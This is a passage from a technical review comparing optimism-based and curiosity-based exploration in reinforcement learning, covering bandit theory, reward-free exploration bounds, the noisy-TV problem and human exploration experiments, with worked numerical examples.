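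Yet one formula can produce both behaviours. Let the agent pick the option with the highest value of

mean + β/√n

The agent chooses B when β · (1/10 − 1/30) exceeds 0.6, that is, when β is above 9. At step 1,000, UCB1 amounts to a β of √(2 ln 1000), or about 3.7. The agent with only a count bonus is the extreme case, where β is so large that the averages no longer affect its choice. Between the two, exploration increases gradually with β. With β = 10 the agent tries B 15 more times before returning to A, and with β = 100 it tries B 547 more times.

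Proving that an agent is optimistic can also require a β above 9. For a problem with one state and two actions, and otherwise the same settings as before (γ = 0.9, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1), the theory behind MBIE-EB requires a β of about 23. An agent with that weight would try B about 180 more times. Its bonus is large enough to cover errors about all future rewards, although in this problem the future is the same whichever option the agent picks. So an optimistic agent ignores B only if its bonus isn't much larger than the problem requires.

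### A poor option that is worth trying

UCB1 ignores B because B can't plausibly be the best option. But an option that can't be best may still matter if trying it reveals something about the others. *The End of Optimism* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows how much an agent can lose by overlooking this in linear bandits, where the options depend on shared unknown quantities, so each payoff is also evidence about other options.

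We can retell their example with fruit. At each step, a robot sells one crate at a market where it doesn't know the prices. A crate of apples brings in the apple price a, a crate of pears brings in the pear price b, and a mixed crate brings in 0.99a + 0.02b. The true prices are a = 1 and b = 0, so apples are the best choice. On average, the mixed crate brings in 0.01 less per sale than apples, and pears bring in 1 less. Each payment varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

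The mixed crate would be the best choice if b were more than half of a. The robot soon learns the apple price by selling apples, but it still has to find out whether the pear price is above 0.5. Over n steps, an agent needs about (2 ln n)/d² tries to rule out a difference of d with enough confidence. If the robot sells pears, their true price differs from this threshold by 0.5, so it needs about 8 ln n sales. Each sale loses 1, so the total loss is about 8 ln n.

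Without pears, the robot has to compare mixed crates directly with apples, and the two differ by only 0.01. This takes 20,000 ln n sales that lose 0.01 each, for a total of 200 ln n. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the general result for a mixed crate that brings (1 − ε)a + αεb. If ε is small enough, the best possible regret in the long run is 2α² ln n with the pears and (2/ε) ln n without them. With the story's values of α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the two formulas give about 110 and 2,760 at a million steps, where ln n is 13.8.

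An optimistic agent could keep selling pears but soon stops. Suppose its margin for pears is √(2 ln n / N) after N sales. Once N passes 2 ln n, the highest plausible pear price falls below 1, the known price of apples, so pears can no longer be the best choice. But the robot needed 8 ln n sales to settle the question about the mixed crate. When the agent stops selling pears, a pear price of 0.6 is still plausible, and at that price the mixed crate would be best. After that, the agent can learn about pears only from mixed crates, each of which gives 1/2,500 as much information about the pear price as a crate of pears.

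Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that this difficulty affects every optimistic algorithm that uses the standard kind of confidence set and whose regret grows slowly on every problem. For each such algorithm, they choose a mixed crate to suit the width of its margin. As ε shrinks, the algorithm's long-run regret grows at least in proportion to 1/ε while the best possible regret stays the same, so the ratio between them can be as large as one likes. The same holds for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible world at random and does what would be best in it.

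These results concern the long run on one particular problem. Both optimism and Thompson sampling are close to the best possible when measured by their worst case over all problems. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a strategy that achieves the optimal long-run rate, but they call it "extraordinarily naive" and leave practical methods to others.

### Weighing loss against information

The optimistic robot tests the pears too little, but a curious robot would test them far too much. If the curious robot maximised information gain about the two prices, it would alternate between selling apples and selling pears, because a mixed crate reveals slightly less about the apple price than apples do and almost nothing about the pear price. It would never stop doing this, and would lose about 500,000 in a million steps.

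Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that takes both considerations into account. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its options so as to minimise

(expected regret)² / (information gain about which option is best)

The information gain here is narrower than the one in curiosity rewards because it measures only how much the agent expects to learn about which option is best, not about the world in general.

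Suppose the robot knows that apples bring 1 and thinks the pear price is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Apples are best if the pear price is 0, but if it is 1, the mixed crate is best, at 1.01.

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain (nats) | Regret² / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 0.005 | 0 | infinite |
| Pears | 0.505 | 0.111 | 2.3 |
| Mixed crate | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Mixed crate 99 times in 100, pears once | 0.010 | 0.00116 | 0.09 |

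The optimistic robot picks the mixed crate, which has the highest possible payoff. The curious robot picks pears, which are by far the most informative. A robot using information-directed sampling sells pears about one time in a hundred. Compared with selling only mixed crates, this doubles the expected regret per step but yields more than 20 times as much information.

According to Russo and Van Roy, information-directed sampling also values information that becomes useful only in combination with later observations, and it gives no value to information that can't help the agent choose. Suppose the robot could give up a sale to learn the price of plums, which it can't sell. An agent with a general curiosity reward might do so. Under information-directed sampling, the plum price adds nothing to the denominator, so the robot never gives up a sale for it. In simulations of several standard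 bandit problems, the method had lower regret than UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling, even on problems that suit those algorithms well. It looks only one step ahead because Bayes-optimal exploration takes much more computation, but even that one step can take a lot when there are many options.

Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, adapted the rule to linear bandits. Their version measures how well an observation would separate the agent's current estimate from the nearest alternatives in which some other option is best. They prove that it reaches the long-run rate that optimism misses, and that its worst-case regret is about as good as the optimistic methods'. The proof of the long-run rate allows large extra losses early on, because some of its smaller terms grow exponentially as the gap between the best option and the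 next best shrinks. In experiments, their version was competitive with UCB over limited periods and could do much better in the long run.

Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, ran the market problem with α = 2 and ε at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, using ten trials of a million steps for each ε. Their method, LinIMED, divides the square of an option's estimated shortfall by the uncertainty about that option, a ratio similar to the one in information-directed sampling. It then adds a term that grows as the uncertainty shrinks, and picks the option with the lowest total. LinIMED had much lower regret than an optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling, and one of its three variants roughly matched information-directed sampling. On another artificial problem, where the available options changed from step to step, two of the variants did only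 about as well as the optimistic algorithm. So the advantage depends on whether poor options carry useful information.

These results weaken the claim that optimism is the tradition that explores only what can matter to the task. The method that best ignores what can't matter to the task is built on information gain, which is a curiosity reward in other settings. The method does this by counting only information about which option is best.

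### Optimism without a task

When there is no task and every reward is zero, UCB1 compares only the margins √(2 ln t / n), so it always picks the option it has tried least, just as it would with a count-based curiosity reward.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for worlds with many states. Their algorithm, UCBZero, takes an existing optimistic algorithm and removes the task reward. It starts every value at H, the number of steps in an episode, and after each action it updates

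Q̄(s,a) ← (1 − w) · Q̄(s,a) + w · [ max over a′ of Q̄(s′,a′) + 2b ]

Here w is a learning rate that falls with the number of visits n, and b is a bonus proportional to 1/√n. The square brackets would normally also contain the task reward. Without it, Q̄ adds up only the bonuses the agent can still collect. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q̄, so it heads for places it has rarely visited, even if they are several gates away.

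After exploration, the designers choose N tasks and fill in the rewards that each recorded step would have earned. The agent then learns a policy for each task from the same records. This works because Q̄ also measures how much the agent could still be wrong. In a world without rewards, every true value is zero, so all of Q̄ is error. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the value estimates for each task is no larger than the error in Q̄. Once Q̄ is small at the start of an episode, the agent can do every task well.

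With a single task, UCBZero's bound on the number of episodes matches, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for the original algorithm, which sees the rewards throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent that only explores can learn as fast as one that balances exploring against exploiting, and that exploiting probably matters only for limiting the reward lost along the way. Keeping to the task therefore need not make an optimistic agent learn faster, although the result compares worst-case bounds, and a known reward can still help a great deal in a particular world.

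The algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) divides its uncertainty bonus by the episode length and uses the result as an "exploration-driven reward function". As in *SOMBRL*, the optimism bonus becomes a curiosity reward once the designers remove the task.

### The price of not knowing the task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) sets a harder problem. The agent first explores without rewards. It is then given a reward function, possibly a worst-case one, and has to compute a near-optimal policy without collecting more data. The same exploration data must therefore be good enough for every possible reward function.

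Their algorithm creates a separate task for each state s and each step h of an episode. The task gives a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and an existing optimistic algorithm learns policies that get there. The agent then collects its data by following policies picked at random from these. Even this agent doesn't have to visit every state for the guarantee to hold. If no policy can reach a state with more than a tiny probability, the state hardly affects the value of any policy for any task. Jin and colleagues note that R-max would also cover the whole world if it ran without a reward function, but it would need far more episodes.

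The mathematical results let us directly compare exploration with and without a known task. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. The bounds leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| What the agent must prepare for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that any method needs in the worst case |
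|---|---|---|
| One known reward function | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
| N tasks, with rewards filled in later (UCBZero) | log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² | log(N) · H²SA/ε² |
| Any reward function (Jin and colleagues) | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |

The lower bounds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of S, the number of states. In a world with 100 states, an agent that has to be ready for any task may need about 100 times as many episodes as one that knows its task. This difference shows how many episodes optimism can save by using the task.

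Preparing for any task takes more exploration because different tasks depend on different details of the world. For a known task, the agent needs to know how good the next state will be on average, which is one number for each action in each state. To be ready for any task, it needs accurate probabilities for all S possible next states. The margin that Kandemir and Çelikok derived from information gain was too wide for the same reason.

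The full extra factor of S, the number of states, applies only if the range of possible tasks is enormous. Zhang and colleagues note that the proof of the lower bound uses a number of reward functions that grows exponentially with S. For 100 states, e^S is about 3 × 10^43. With 1,000 tasks, UCBZero needs more experience by a factor of ln 1,000, or about 7, instead of 100. An agent that has to prepare for a moderate number of tasks can therefore explore the whole world with little more experience than it would need to learn one of them.

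How much extra exploration an agent needs when it doesn't know the reward also depends on what it knows about the structure of its world. In linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that the agent needs no extra exploration.

### An optimism bonus that fades like a curiosity reward

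Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, reduced the cost of preparing for any task with an algorithm called RF-Express. Its bonus falls like 1/n, where earlier methods for this problem had used 1/√n. It needs about

H³SA · (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

episodes, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a single known reward function, Ménard and colleagues prove a bound of H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε² for a related algorithm, provided ε is small. The extra S in the brackets is again the price of not knowing the task. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, the brackets contain 103 in one case and 3 in the other, though the omitted logarithms make the real difference smaller.

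If an agent has no task reward and only one state, the speed at which the bonus shrinks with the visit count n makes no difference, because any shrinking bonus favours the option the agent has tried least. The speed matters when the agent adds up bonuses along a route. Suppose one route passes through a place the agent has visited 4 times and another it has visited 10,000 times, while a second route passes through two places it has visited 9 times each. With a 1/√n bonus, the routes total 0.51 and 0.67, so the agent takes the second. With a 1/n bonus, they total 0.250 and 0.222, so it takes the first, which includes the least-visited place. Ménard and colleagues say their faster-shrinking bonus makes the agent explore more for this kind of reason.

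This seems to conflict with Kolter and Ng's proof that an agent with a 1/n bonus stops exploring too soon. But in their proof the agent leaves an option because another one offers a known task reward, and here there is no task reward to compete with exploration. RF-Express also applies the missing square root at a later step. Its 1/n bonus, multiplied by a slowly growing factor, is an upper confidence bound on the divergence between the agent's estimated transition probabilities and the true ones. The algorithm adds up these bounds over an episode and takes the square root of the sum to bound the error in value. It stops exploring when that bound is small enough.

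Ménard and colleagues therefore interpret RF-Express as reducing the largest plausible divergence between the agent's model and the world. Its bonus is a confidence bound, as in optimism, but it bounds the agent's ignorance of the world, which an information-gain reward is meant to reduce.

### Uncertainty about returns or about the world

The theory predicts that a known task should narrow an optimistic agent's exploration. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, tested this with simulated robots that see only images. Their agent, LOVE (latent optimistic value exploration), has five models of the world. Each model predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions and how much task reward will follow in the long run. The agent then explores with a policy that maximises

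mean predicted return + β · (standard deviation of the five predictions)

β starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per episode. A separate policy, which the researchers use for evaluation, maximises only the mean.

Seyde and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. Its models' predictions soon agree about walking, which earns a high reward, but still disagree about the details of how it falls over. An agent rewarded for uncertainty about the world would have a reason to study falling. LOVE gives the robot little reason to do so, because all its models predict a low return. Similarly, in a task that rewards only swinging a pendulum up, LOVE stopped exploring the remaining uncertain movements once it could reach the top and those movements offered little prospect of improvement.

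They compared LOVE with three other agents. LVE is LOVE with β fixed at zero, so it has the five models but no optimism. Dreamer has a single model and explores by adding random noise. The curious agent is Dreamer with an added reward for disagreement among several models about what will happen next. The table gives average scores after 300,000 steps on six of the twelve tasks.

| Task | LOVE | LVE (no optimism) | Dreamer | Dreamer with curiosity |
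|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, sparse reward | 935 | 864 | 584 | 639 |
| Cheetah, running, sparse reward | 614 | 606 | 259 | 514 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 631 | 192 | 388 | 219 |
| Pendulum | 641 | 639 | 320 | 177 |
| Cheetah, running | 771 | 753 | 655 | 760 |
| Finger, spinning | 584 | 605 | 348 | 380 |

In the sparse versions of walking and running, Seyde and colleagues replaced all rewards below a threshold with zero. The curious agent scored on average 35 percent below LOVE, both on the four tasks they group together as having sparse rewards and on the other eight. They conclude that exploring uncertain rewards works better than exploring uncertain events.

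The comparison is weaker evidence for this than the averages suggest. LVE, which has no exploration bonus, scored only 11 percent below LOVE on the first group and 12 percent below on the second. Much of LOVE's lead over the curious agent therefore seems to come from its five models, whose average is more reliable than a single prediction. A cleaner test would give both agents the same five models and vary only the kind of disagreement that the bonus rewards. The scores also varied widely between runs. On the cartpole task, where optimism seems to have helped most, the standard deviation was 259 for LOVE and 199 for the curious agent.

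On the four sparse tasks, adding the curiosity reward reduced Dreamer's shortfall relative to LOVE from 46 percent to 35 percent. On the other eight, it increased the shortfall from 29 percent to 35 percent. One would expect this if exploring irrelevant things hurts performance more when the task reward already shows the agent where to go.

### When almost everything might matter

Seyde and colleagues also ran LOVE without any reward. The agent started inside a trap whose one exit was only slightly wider than the agent. LOVE got out in both versions of the trap and explored much more of the area outside than LVE or Dreamer. LVE could come to predict that there was no reward anywhere and never test that prediction. The predictions of LOVE's models still differed for places it hadn't visited, and since the predicted rewards gave it no guidance, it headed for those places. Seyde and colleagues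 call this intrinsic exploration.

The same change happens in any task until the agent finds its first reward. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) points out that sparse rewards initially provide no signal for choosing actions. If no option has given a reward yet, UCB1 behaves as it does without a task and picks the one it has tried least. Repeated failure alone can't rule an option out, because the others look no better. But if by step 1,000 the agent knows of an option that reliably gives 0.8, UCB1 will pass over an option that has given nothing in 22 tries, because that option's margin, √(2 ln 1000 / 22), has fallen to 0.79.

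Knowledge of the task can narrow the search even before the agent finds a reward. If the apple robot knows that apples grow only on trees, it can ignore the shed next to the far orchard. If it knows only that no place yields more than 5 kilograms a step, under R-max it values the untried shed as highly as any untried orchard and has to look inside. An optimistic agent rules out only options it has reason to think can't yield a reward, so it also keeps considering a dangerous option as long as the reward might be large. When the task is vague or rewards are rare, the optimistic robot searches nearly everywhere a curious one would, until it finds a reward large enough that the other places aren't worth visiting.

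## Do both get caught by noise?

An agent that explores nearly everywhere will still finish if every place eventually becomes familiar. But chance events never become predictable, so an agent rewarded for surprise can spend the rest of its time on them. In the simplest version of this trap, the noisy TV, a curious agent gets caught but an optimistic one doesn't. In harder versions, whether either agent gets caught depends on what it treats as new.

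### Errors that never shrink

Suppose someone puts a television in the shed next to the far orchard. Each press of the remote turns the screen black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The robot's best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the prediction-error reward ½ · ‖x − x̂‖² is 0.125 for every press, even after a million presses. If the weight on curiosity is above 24, the robot never leaves the shed, because pressing the remote earns more reward than the 3 kilograms of apples it could pick in the same step.

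A confidence interval measures how well the agent knows an average, not how much single outcomes vary. Suppose the shed instead holds a machine that drops a kilogram of apples half the time and nothing otherwise. Single outcomes stay as unpredictable as ever, but the interval around the average keeps narrowing with more tries. Noise slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, so the agent is soon comparing the machine with the orchard on average yield.

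Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, express the difference in one equation. They measure prediction error as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its expected value has two parts:

expected surprise = divergence between world and model + entropy of the world

The entropy is the average surprise that remains when the model is perfect. If the robot's model gives white a probability of 60 percent, its expected surprise is 0.71 nats, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.02 is divergence, which learning removes.

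The curiosity reward is therefore never smaller than the divergence, just as an optimistic margin should never be smaller than the agent's error. But the curiosity reward doesn't shrink to zero as the agent learns, as a good margin would, which is why Jarrett and colleagues describe ordinary curiosity as a poor approximation to optimistic exploration.

Burda and colleagues gave the problem its best-known demonstration in 2018, in a simulated maze with a television whose channel the agent could change.

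### When every frame is new

The optimistic robot escapes because it recognises that it is doing the same thing again. Suppose the television now has 50 channels, and each press of the remote picks one at random. The robot can count how often it has seen the current channel or how often it has pressed the remote. The table compares the two count bonuses with the surprise reward of a robot that has learned the channels' probabilities.

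| Presses so far | Surprise | 1/√(times it has seen the channel) | 1/√(presses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| 500,000 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

Both count bonuses fade, but the one based on channels is always about seven times as large, because the presses are spread over 50 channels. The gap widens with more channels. A screen of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white at random, can show about 10^30 different frames. Almost every frame is new, so if the robot counts frames, the bonus stays at 1 however often it presses.

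An optimism bonus gives no protection here if the robot treats each frame as a separate state. Under R-max, every frame offers untried actions, which the robot values at 50 each. Picking in the far orchard forever is worth only 30, so the robot keeps going back to the shed. R-max's guarantee still holds, but the number of bad steps it allows grows with the number of states, and the robot has 10^30 states. The clock in the MiniHack games of Henaff and colleagues made a count bonus fail in the same way.

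Jarrett and colleagues observed something similar with RND in a small maze without task rewards. Four blocks stood in the agent's way, and they counted how many it got past. Without noise, RND passed all four, and so did BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for prediction error. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second, while RND still explored the whole maze. Jarrett and colleagues then covered a random quarter of the frames with random pixels, and both agents did worse. In the hardest version, the pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore endlessly chose to do nothing, and RND also did much worse.

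In principle, RND's fixed target should make it immune to noise. But if the noise is varied enough, the predictor may never learn to match the target well, so its error stays high. The evidence on count bonuses is indirect, since RND only resembles a count. Jarrett and colleagues also ran each version with just three random seeds.

### An alarm that may never ring

A count bonus can also mislead an agent that sees only a few different things. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

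- If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark.
- If it plays, it gets no answer, but the display stays on and responds to its button presses with partly random digits and colours.

In both modes, the agent can keep pressing buttons and will notice the alarm if it rings. It already knows the rule that produces the digits and colours, so it can't learn anything from the display.

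Every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. Viteri and colleagues reward the agent with 1/√N̂, where the pseudo-count N̂ is the number of times the agent has already seen the label, plus one. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it sees a label, 0.71 the second and 0.58 the third.

After inspection, the dark display gives only zeros, and so does the alarm until it rings. At most two observations in the whole run are not zero, so over 64 steps the agent collects a bonus of at most about 16.4. An agent that plays instead can keep pressing the button that makes the display show 2 or 3 at random, which earns about 24 on average and never less than 19.5. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. They chose 64 to keep the proof simple, so the real threshold may be lower.

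Information gain leads to the opposite choice. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior probability of one half that the alarm never rings, a quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, an eighth that it rings at the second, and so on. Inspecting yields one bit at once. An agent that plays learns the same thing gradually from the alarm's silence, and in the long run both agents can expect to gain two bits. With any discount factor below 1, earlier information is worth more, so an agent that maximises information gain always inspects. It is indifferent only if its future is endless and undiscounted. In that case, an agent that maximises the count bonus is indifferent too, because its total bonus is infinite in both modes.

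#### What the playing agent misses

To measure what an agent misses by playing, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone could use its record to imitate the observations of an agent that inspected. While the alarm is silent, the playing agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any method of filling in the missing answer must therefore treat both cases alike, and it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Guessing with a fair coin is wrong exactly half the time in each case, so the playing agent's deficiency is 1/2. Waiting longer doesn't reduce it, because the alarm could still ring later.

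Imitation works perfectly in the other direction. An inspecting agent's record contains the answer and everything the alarm did, and anyone who knows the display's rule can generate its digits and colours by flipping coins. Inspecting therefore yields strictly more evidence. An agent that inspects with probability s has a deficiency of (1 − s)/2.

The figure of 1/2 describes the worst case, and the agent is usually less ignorant than that. Under the prior above, if the alarm hasn't rung after ten opportunities, the probability that it will still ring is about one in a thousand. The playing agent is then almost certain of the answer, and usually right.

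#### Variety or learning

In this environment, the agent's behavior depends on whether the bonus rewards variety or information gain, not on whether it is a form of optimism or curiosity. A reward for surprise also makes the agent play, at every discount factor below 1. So does empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe. The pseudo-count bonus has the form of an optimism bonus, but here it has the same effect as these rewards for variety. Information gain is a curiosity reward, and it leads the agent to the evidence.

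The result covers only policies that exactly maximise these rewards, without any task reward. An optimism bonus normally supplements a task reward. If the task depended on the alarm, the agent would have another reason to inspect it. If it didn't, missing the answer wouldn't reduce the agent's task reward. Viteri and colleagues also don't show that a learning agent would find these policies.

The result also depends on counting observations, whereas MBIE-EB counts actions in each state. If we treat each mode as a single state, the same buttons are available in both, so the agent can collect the same bonuses in either mode and is drawn to neither the display nor the answer.

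Rewards for learning can also go wrong. In another example, Viteri and colleagues give the agent 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875, while the second earns 1 for each bit, for a total of 3. An agent with this reward chooses the second option and learns less, because its probabilities change more in total over the three steps.

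### Paying only for what the agent can learn

Jarrett and colleagues remove the part of prediction error that is due to chance by measuring how well the agent can explain an outcome in hindsight. For example, someone who bets that a roll will be a six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can conclude afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. That fact fully explains the loss to anyone who knows the game.

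One network looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary z of the part that was due to chance. Another network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. The reward is

(1/λ) · reconstruction error + dependence of z on state and action

where λ is a constant. Without the second term, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. The reconstruction would then always be perfect, and the agent would never be curious about anything. The second term discourages this, because whatever the agent could have predicted from the state and action doesn't belong in z.

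Jarrett and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the divergence between the world and the agent's model. Unlike ordinary curiosity, this gives an upper bound on the model's error that falls to zero if the networks can represent the world and learn it perfectly. Like the bonus in RF-Express, though, the reward bounds the agent's error about the world, not about task reward.

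Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. In the maze, it explored as well with each kind of noise as without any. They also tested it in Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. With no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. BYOL-Hindsight also outperformed BYOL-Explore in most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, but they ran each of these only once.

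#### Learning progress

Instead of explaining the noise, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's second proposal and reward the agent for improving its predictions. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how wrong the first network was before its latest update. The reward is

expected log error before the update − log error now

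If the squared error in a new part of the orchard falls from an expected 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. For the black-and-white television, the squared error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the network's error directly with that of an older copy can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something, so they average over earlier errors instead. Under simplified assumptions about the noise, they show that the resulting reward is at least proportional to information gain and is zero only when information gain is zero.

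One of their tests used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the percentage that each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) |
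|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from earlier states in the episode (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise hurt LPM least, but without noise three of the other rewards led to more exploration. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results over five runs had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Ensemble disagreement estimates uncertainty, which optimism relies on, and it worked far better under noise than prediction error did. Random outcomes alone don't keep an ensemble's members disagreeing once they have all learned the same average.

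The results were similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places. LPM visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up random pictures (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited slightly more places than LPM (1,276 versus about 1,269). LPM had the best score in four of six Atari tests, which covered three games with and without noise.

Hou and colleagues also compared rewards for predictable and random sequences of handwritten digits. LPM's rewards for both fell to nearly zero after about 150 steps. AMA, an earlier method that estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps. Until then, it gave the two kinds of sequence different rewards, so an agent using it could still choose the noise.

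### Do people get caught?

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also get caught by noise. They recruited 63 volunteers through their university in Lausanne and analysed the data of 57. Each participant moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs under the current image. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. From the fourth image on the path, one disc led into a region of 50 images. There, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

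Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. They didn't know that the path almost always led to the same goal. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million, so nobody found them. The goal at the end of the path was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 for 19 and 4 for 17. After the first round, the 2-franc group had good reason to hope for something better, while the 4-franc group already had the best reward.

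#### Hope for a better reward

People searched longer before returning to the known goal when it was less valuable, and they spent more of that time in the random region. *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of about −0.5 for both measures. In the 2-franc group, the search didn't get shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, although they had nothing to gain there.

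Poor memory doesn't explain this behaviour. When the experimenters later asked participants to connect the images, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal. Sixteen participants, or 28 percent, also drew the link between the path and one particular image from the random region, and half of them had never experienced that transition.

#### Which reward fits the behaviour?

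To find out what drove the search, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning algorithms to participants' choices. Three received an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for information gain and one for surprise. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic estimates of the task reward. They fitted each one to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest.

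The novelty algorithm described most participants best, overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty algorithm correctly predicted more than 40 percent of choices in the first round and more than 60 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The value of the known goal mainly affected how much people explored, not which algorithm described them best. Hope for a better reward therefore seems to have strengthened novelty seeking without replacing it.

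The novelty reward in this algorithm was −ln(frequency), where the frequency is roughly the share of past steps that the agent spent at that image. Suppose an agent spends half its time in the random region and half on the path. Each of the 50 random images has a frequency of 1 percent, so visiting one earns a reward of 4.6. Each of the six path images has a frequency of about 8 percent, so visiting one earns 2.5. If the agent keeps dividing its time this way, these rewards stay the same. A count bonus of 1/√n would also be larger for the random images, but it would shrink, and the known goal would eventually outweigh it. The experiment therefore supports a drive towards rare images, but not specifically a count bonus.

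The optimistic algorithm also stops searching the random region eventually. In the study's supplementary materials, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that its expected reward for an action falls towards zero as it repeats the action without success. If the reward it is searching for is much larger than the known one, the algorithm stays in the random region for a time. But after enough unsuccessful visits, it returns to the known goal, however large the reward it was searching for. The 2-franc group's searching showed no such decline, although four rounds may be too few to reveal a slow one.

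Modirshanechi and colleagues stress that their algorithms, with about 30 parameters, summarise behaviour and may not describe how people think. They also group other researchers' methods by how those methods respond to randomness. They place bonuses based on density models, such as the pseudo-count, with novelty. They place the optimal exploration bonuses of reinforcement learning theory with information gain, because these vanish as experience accumulates. Optimism bonuses therefore fall into both groups, much as they do with the alarm.

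Other experiments show people seeking out what they can learn. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress in learning it. When they moved on, their choice was influenced by both how much progress they expected to make and how novel the next environment looked.

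The difference may come from people's goals. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study of exploration in a network of images, also found that novelty seeking explained people's choices better than optimistic starting values or a preference for uncertain or surprising outcomes. Its participants knew that a reward existed but not how to reach it, so it made sense to try the places they had visited least. According to the study, seeking uncertainty might have been more reasonable if the task had been to draw an accurate map.

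## Are both stand-ins for the value of information?

Someone looking for a reward has reason to visit unfamiliar places, because the reward might be there. Lidayan and colleagues apply this reasoning to every exploration bonus, which they treat as a substitute for the value of information. They argue that an ideal agent would need no bonus, because it would explore exactly when it expected to gain more task reward from what it learned than it gave up by exploring.

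### A caterpillar that plans through its own learning

In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed beside a bush. Eating the weed yields a reward of 21 per step, and crawling between the plants subtracts 5. The bush has a one in ten chance of yielding 150 per step, and otherwise yields nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420.

Suppose the caterpillar plans as if its beliefs will never change. Eating at the bush yields 15 per step on average, so moving there for good is worth −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05 = 280. This is less than 420, so the caterpillar stays on the weed and never learns what the bush holds.

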